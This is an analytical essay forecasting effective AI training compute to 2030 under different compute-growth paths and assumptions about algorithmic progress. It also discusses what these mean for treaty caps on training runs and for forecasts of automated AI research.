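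The first path's growth of 3.3× a year is slower than the recent trend. Frontier training compute has grown about 5× a year since 2020, and five more years at that rate would take it to 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Growth of 3.3× a year also matches the construction of data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* finds that the capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months, or about 3.3× a year, although the trend runs to April 2028 and so includes sites that don't exist yet. Epoch AI also expects a pause within that period, with no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

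Increasing training compute will be harder after 2028. Meta's Hyperion site should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about a third of what the first path needs even for an 8.6-month run. At the prices in *AI in 2030*, a cluster for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $400 billion. The report used a 1.3× yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar. If the more recent rate of 1.49× lasted for five years, the cost would be about half as much. Training data could also be scarce. Nesov expects the largest model of 2028 to have less than a quarter of the data it could ideally use.

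He projects 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ for 2031, which implies about 10²⁹ in 2030. This agrees with *AI in 2030*, although both forecasts extend many of the same industry trends. The first path is therefore plausible, but somewhat above the middle of the range the evidence supports.

The slow path needs little construction beyond what companies already plan. Hyperion alone could supply the required 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about nine weeks. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a conservative scenario in which investment in the largest cluster stops at $30 billion because progress is disappointing. At $200 billion for 10²⁹ FLOP, $30 billion would buy a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, almost exactly the slow path. Developers could still choose smaller runs, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, but the largest run of 2030 is more likely to exceed the slow path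 than fall short.

The third path, in which the largest run stays at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP until 2030, is a limiting case. Every developer would have to refrain from using existing hardware for runs many times larger, and Nesov's estimate suggests that someone has already passed that level. Only a strict, well-enforced cap would be likely to hold runs to that size.

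## Effective compute in 2030 under each assumption

The three paths for physical compute end in mid-2030 at 2 × 10²⁹, 1.6 × 10²⁸ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Multiplying each by the gain from five more years of algorithmic progress gives effective compute, the FLOP needed to get the same result with mid-2025 algorithms. These results are illustrative because they assume steady growth for five years and start from a training run estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

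### Progress of 3× a year

Under the calendar assumption, a gain of 3× a year compounds to 3⁵, or 243×, on every path. The other two assumptions make the gain depend on compute, so they need a conversion rate between the two. Whitfill and colleagues cite past growth of 4–5× a year in the training compute of frontier models. Taking the middle of that range, suppose that the gain tripled in each year that compute grew 4.5×. If the gain is a power of compute, the power is

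ln 3 / ln 4.5 ≈ 0.73

Compute grows 400-fold on the fastest path, so the gain is 400^0.73, or about 79×. The gain is about 13× on the slow path and 1× if compute doesn't grow.

| Growth of largest run | Physical FLOP | Effective FLOP, calendar assumption | Effective FLOP, gain follows compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3× a year | 2 × 10²⁹ | 4.9 × 10³¹ (243×) | 1.6 × 10³¹ (79×) | 3 |
| 2× a year | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 3.9 × 10³⁰ (243×) | 2.0 × 10²⁹ (13×) | 19 |
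| None | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ (243×) | 5 × 10²⁶ (1×) | 243 |

The last two results in each row would match if compute kept growing 4.5× a year. At that rate, the largest run would reach about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030, more than four times the 2024 feasibility estimate. So even on the fastest path, compute grows too slowly to sustain the old rate of progress.

If the algorithmic gain depends on physical compute, a slowdown in compute growth reduces effective compute through both. Moving from the fastest path to the slow one cuts physical compute by a factor of 12.5 and the algorithmic gain by a factor of 6.

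The choice of 4.5× matters only a little. If compute had grown 4.1× a year in the past, the gains would be 106× and 15× on the two growing paths, and at 5× a year they would be 60× and 11×. Experiment compute probably grew at a somewhat different rate from training compute, but using the same power for both means that any difference between the scale and experiment assumptions comes from the assumptions themselves.

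### Slower and faster progress

A rate of 1.5× is close to what Patel and Han measured in small models, and 10× is Anson Ho's best guess for all of training. Recalibrating to these rates gives powers of 0.27 and 1.53.

| Past gain per year | Growth of largest run | Effective FLOP, calendar assumption | Effective FLOP, gain follows compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 3.3× a year | 1.5 × 10³⁰ (7.6×) | 1.0 × 10³⁰ (5.0×) | 1.5 |
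| 1.5× | 2× a year | 1.2 × 10²⁹ (7.6×) | 4.1 × 10²⁸ (2.5×) | 3 |
| 1.5× | None | 3.8 × 10²⁷ (7.6×) | 5 × 10²⁶ (1×) | 7.6 |
| 10× | 3.3× a year | 2 × 10³⁴ (100,000×) | 1.9 × 10³³ (9,600×) | 10 |
| 10× | 2× a year | 1.6 × 10³³ (100,000×) | 3.2 × 10³⁰ (200×) | 500 |
| 10× | None | 5 × 10³¹ (100,000×) | 5 × 10²⁶ (1×) | 100,000 |

On the fastest compute path, the annual rate of algorithmic progress matters far more than the choice of assumption. Raising the rate from 1.5× to 10× multiplies effective compute by about 13,000 under the calendar assumption and by about 1,900 if the gain follows compute, while switching assumptions changes effective compute by at most a factor of 10. With no growth in compute, the choice of assumption matters more than the rate. If the gain follows compute, the gain is 1× whatever the past rate was, so a better estimate of that rate wouldn't change the result.

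The largest numbers in the table are hard to take literally, because nobody could carry out the comparison that defines the gain. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal run of 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2025 methods would need about 260 quadrillion tokens, 13 times the top of the range that Epoch AI projected for 2030.

Progress might also level off. Epoch AI's 2023 interactive forecasting model assumes that algorithmic gains grow exponentially and then flatten out at a limit. The median limit, about 160,000× over 2023 methods, is a guess from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. At 10× a year, developers would have used up a factor of 100 by mid-2025, which would leave about 1,600× for all later progress and rule out the 100,000×. At 3× a year, the same limit would make almost no difference by 2030.

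### A cap on the largest run

These tables can't distinguish the scale assumption from the experiment assumption because both kinds of compute grow at the same rate in them. If a cap instead held the largest run at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP until 2030 while developers kept buying chips for experiments, the three assumptions would each give a different result, with the power still at 0.73.

| Assumption | Effective FLOP if experiment compute grows 32-fold | Effective FLOP if it grows 400-fold |
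|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 1.2 × 10²⁹ (243×) | 1.2 × 10²⁹ (243×) |
| Experiment | 6.3 × 10²⁷ (13×) | 4.0 × 10²⁸ (79×) |
| Scale | 5 × 10²⁶ (1×) | 5 × 10²⁶ (1×) |

OpenAI's research and development compute grew roughly 2.7-fold in 2025. Five years at that rate would multiply experiment compute by about 140, which would give a gain of 38× under the experiment assumption.

A forecaster could badly misjudge this case by looking only at total research compute. Whitfill and colleagues use the total in their main formula, and in an appendix they work out when this is safe. With X for experiment compute and C for training compute, effective compute grows at

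growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of X

Using the growth of the total for both terms requires a correction of

(X's share − (λ/β) × C's share) × (growth of C − growth of X)

They find it plausible that one of these two factors is close to zero in practice, but under a cap neither would be close to zero. Suppose training initially takes 10 percent of research compute, and experiment compute then grows 32-fold. Total research compute grows 29-fold, so the main formula gives a rise in effective compute of 29^1.73, or about 340-fold, when the correct rise is 13-fold.

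The gain of 1× on the no-growth path needs a correction too, at least under the experiment assumption. The power of 0.73 describes where growth settles in the long run. If experiment compute stopped growing in mid-2025, developers would still run as many experiments each year as before, and they would keep finding improvements, though more slowly as the easy ones ran out. Solving the innovation equation with constant experiment compute and a starting growth rate of g₀ gives

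G = (1 + β·g₀·t)^(1/β)

If progress starts at 3× a year, g₀ is ln 3. With λ at 1, β is 1.37 and the gain after five years is 4.8×, compared with 9.8× if λ is 0.5. The same correction, with λ at 1, raises the gain from 13× to 22× on the slow path and from 79× to 94× on the fastest path. Forecasters who use only the long-run formula will therefore be somewhat too pessimistic about the first few years of a slowdown.

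Hiring would also help. Whitfill and colleagues cite a figure that puts growth in OpenAI's staff at about 1.6× a year. In an appendix, they give researchers two-thirds of the weight in research effort and set λ/β at 0.95. With those values, staff growth alone gives a long-run gain of about 4.5× over five years. With the one-third weight that Ho and Whitfill used, the gain is about 2×. Both gains are far below 243×, but they are another reason to doubt that the gain would stay at exactly 1×.

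### No new methods after 2025

The gains of 79× and 13× assume that developers keep introducing new methods as compute grows. If they only scale up their mid-2025 methods, the gain over those methods is 1× on every path, and effective compute equals physical compute.

With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues published, an analyst who measured against LSTMs would see the transformer's gain rise another tenfold on the fastest path and about fourfold on the slow one. The tenfold rise would look like algorithmic progress of 59 percent a year, even if nobody had discovered a better algorithm.

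This is also a reason to distrust the calibration. Past rates of 3× a year come from comparisons with older methods, so they may include gains that known methods made simply because runs got larger. Those gains disappear once mid-2025 methods become the reference. If they made up half of past progress on a logarithmic scale, new methods contributed only √3, or about 1.7×, a year. The calendar assumption would then give 16× over five years instead of 243×. Nobody knows the share, since it can't be inferred from published models and the LSTM experiments cover only one big change of architecture.

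### From effective compute to a forecast

Epoch AI's 2023 model shows how forecasters turn such numbers into probabilities. It calculates effective compute by multiplying projected spending on the largest training run by the FLOP that a dollar buys and by the algorithmic gain. It compares the result with a probability distribution for the effective compute that transformative AI (AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution) would require. The distribution comes from a scaling law and from guesses about how much of a model's text an expert would have to read to tell it from a human's. The model draws thousands of random values for the inputs, and the probability is the share of draws in which effective compute exceeds the requirement.

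With its default settings, which are old, the model gave a 57 percent chance by 2030. It uses the calendar assumption, so lower spending reduces physical compute but not the algorithmic gain.

A simplified forecast shows how the spread between the assumptions matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks automating AI research would take between 5 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10³⁸ FLOP of effective compute, and gives each of the 12 orders of magnitude in that range the same probability. Each tenfold increase in effective compute within the range then adds 100/12, or about 8, percentage points to the probability that there is enough to automate AI research.

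| Growth of largest run | Calendar, at 1.5× / 3× / 10× a year | Gain follows compute, calibrated to 1.5× / 3× / 10× |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3× a year | 29% / 42% / 63% | 28% / 38% / 55% |
| 2× a year | 20% / 32% / 54% | 16% / 22% / 32% |
| None | 7% / 20% / 42% | 0% / 0% / 0% |

At 3× a year, the choice of assumption changes the forecast by 4 percentage points on the fastest path, 11 on the slow path and 20 with no growth. On the slow path, a factor of 19 in effective compute moves the forecast by only 11 points because the forecaster was so unsure about the requirement. If all the probability were within six orders of magnitude above the same starting point, every gap would double, as long as effective compute stayed inside that range.

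The zeros are partly an artefact of starting the range exactly at the 2025 run and taking the gain of 1× literally. A range that started lower would need a further adjustment, because developers have already reached those lower levels and automation hasn't happened. Epoch AI made this kind of adjustment for training runs up to about 10²⁵ FLOP.

A forecaster who can't choose between the assumptions could weight them equally, which gives 27 percent on the slow path at 3× a year. Averaging the effective compute itself would be a mistake, because the average of 3.9 × 10³⁰ and 2.0 × 10²⁹ is about 2 × 10³⁰, which is nearly the calendar answer and hardly reflects the other assumption.

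Effective compute can also be converted into METR's time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues found that the horizon grows roughly in proportion to effective compute raised to the power of 0.45. With algorithmic progress at 3× a year, the horizon on the fastest path would grow about 180-fold by 2030 under the calendar assumption and 110-fold if the gain follows compute. On the slow path, it would grow 58-fold under the calendar assumption and 15-fold if the gain follows compute. The exponent comes from two families of older models, so these figures are even rougher than the probabilities.

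These estimates do not account for AI systems speeding up the research. In his post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives roughly a 15 percent chance that automated AI research would lead to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. On the no-growth path, one such year would raise effective compute to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP, slightly more than the fastest path reaches in five years under the calendar assumption at 3× a year.

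### What past progress at fixed compute implies

J. Tillman's August 2026 Forethought essay on scale-dependent algorithms uses two totals for algorithmic progress from 2017 to 2025, both from the first version of the MIT study. The total is 21,400× (about 3.5× a year) with growing compute budgets and 155× (about 1.9× a year) with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Forecasters should probably expect less progress if compute stops growing. At 1.9× a year, five years on the no-growth path would give a gain of 23× and an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of the calendar result. Even that may be too high, because almost all of the 155× gain came from the transformer. The scale-invariant changes in the revised study add up to only 2.6×, which, spread over the same eight years, would give 1.8× in five. The choice between 23× and 1.8× depends on whether one expects another discovery as large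 as the transformer before 2030.

But the 155× applies to training runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the same discovery would give a larger gain at a higher fixed budget. Under the constants Gundlach and colleagues published, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 90× for a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP and about 200,000× for a run of 5 × 10²⁶, though extrapolating the curves that far is risky. If developers had held their runs at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP since 2017, algorithmic progress at that fixed budget would have been faster than what they achieved while scaling up. A forecaster therefore can't carry the rate from one budget to another, and scale dependence doesn't imply slow progress at every fixed budget.

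Tillman argues for a second, more hopeful inference by picturing undiscovered methods as a series of pools. Each pool contains methods that matter only above a certain amount of compute, and researchers gain access to it when their compute budgets reach that level. If this is right, past progress is weak evidence about what the next pool contains, and forecasters should be less confident that the future will resemble the past.

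The evidence for rich pools at higher levels is mostly analogy. The human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do calculations that no other primate can, and there is probably more to gain from organising 10,000 people well than from organising 10. These comparisons make the idea easier to understand, but they don't show how large the next pool is. It might be nearly empty, so they are a reason to widen a forecast in both directions. They matter least if compute stays fixed at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because developers then never reach a new pool.

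In the essay, Tillman treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against extrapolating past rates, and as part of a plausible argument either for or against an acceleration on fixed hardware. The lower estimate is at least supported by a measurement, so it deserves more weight than the higher one in a forecast that ends in 2030.

### Whether larger runs make methods easier to find

The pool model also implies that good methods get easier to recognise as experiments grow. A new method may beat a carefully tuned old one by too little to notice in a small trial, but a scale-dependent method wins by more in a large one. Tillman imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. A good transformer would then beat the LSTM by 1,000×, and even a badly built one might beat it by 100×, so somebody would surely notice.

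The historical record fits this poorly. A commenter on Josephson's post points out that the three largest advances identified by the Chicago team were all first developed at tiny scale. Later refinements probably relied on bigger experiments, but the commenter is unsure how much those refinements added and thinks small experiments with careful scaling analysis could plausibly have found them too.

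Larger trials may be more useful for rejecting methods than for finding them. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A developer who could run only small trials would waste effort on these. That would slow progress, but it wouldn't keep the developer from finding a method as good as the transformer.

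This matters for any policy that lets training runs grow while trying to hold back algorithmic progress. Tillman regards scale dependence as moderate evidence that such a policy would fail, because growing runs would make the forbidden methods obvious. The commenter's objection weakens that reasoning but doesn't make the policy more workable, because if researchers can find major advances with very little compute, a government would find it even harder to stop them.

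### Caps on training runs

The opposite policy is to limit training runs and put less emphasis on algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring from 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week. The ban's threshold is slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave a buffer against algorithmic progress. The paper forecasts algorithmic progress of 3× a year, so the treaty would also restrict research on algorithms.

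Tillman replies that this 3× is probably too high for a world with fixed compute. If most past improvements depended on larger training runs, a compute cap would stay effective for longer than the drafters expect, and there would be less need to ban and police research.

One way to test this is to estimate how long it would take for a run at the cap to match a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run that uses mid-2025 methods. Matching it requires a 500× gain.

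| Fall in required compute | Basis | Years to a 500× gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16× a year | Scher's median for catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 2.2 |
| 3× a year | The treaty drafters' figure | 5.7 |
| 1.9× a year | 155× over eight years at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 9.9 |
| 1.13× a year | Scale-invariant changes only, 2.6× over eight years | About 50 |

The first row is a serious problem for Tillman's argument. A regulator who caps training runs wants to know how fast small runs will reach capabilities that large ones already have, which is what catch-up progress measures. The fixed-compute figures in the last two rows come from experiments on pre-training loss and leave out improvements in data, distillation and post-training, which are the ones most likely to help a developer who can't use a larger run.

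Scher's rate is probably too high for a world with a cap, though. Developers achieved it while others kept training larger models, whose outputs they could copy. A working cap would stop the supply of new larger models but leave the existing ones. The drafters count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many with openly available parameters. The draft treaty would limit further training of such models to 10²³ FLOP, but a developer could still use their outputs as training data for a permitted run, unless the treaty prevented that too. Researchers working under a cap would also have a strong incentive to look for methods that suit small runs. The cap would very likely last longer than the first row implies, but this evidence doesn't justify planning for it to last 50 years.

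A limit on each training run also doesn't cap the total compute used for experiments. Under the experiment assumption, developers could use their spare chips to run thousands of permitted trials and keep improving what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can do. Barnett projects that the median innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop by 2028, and thinks caps on experiments at that level may slow algorithmic progress. The case for dropping the treaty's research restrictions is therefore strong only if the scale assumption is right and the experiment assumption is wrong.

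The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. By Tillman's account, its plan, *AI 2040*, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Runs would grow about 4.6× a year, close to the 4.5× used in the calibration, so the calendar assumption and the compute-linked one give similar answers. Without restrictions, nine years of algorithmic progress at 3× a year would produce a gain of about 20,000×, and progress that followed compute would produce about 24,000×. The restrictions would have to prevent almost all of this gain to keep effective compute near physical compute. A late failure could also be worse than an early one. In Tillman's example, a method worth 3× today might be worth 100× by the time somebody finds it, because training runs will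 be so much larger.
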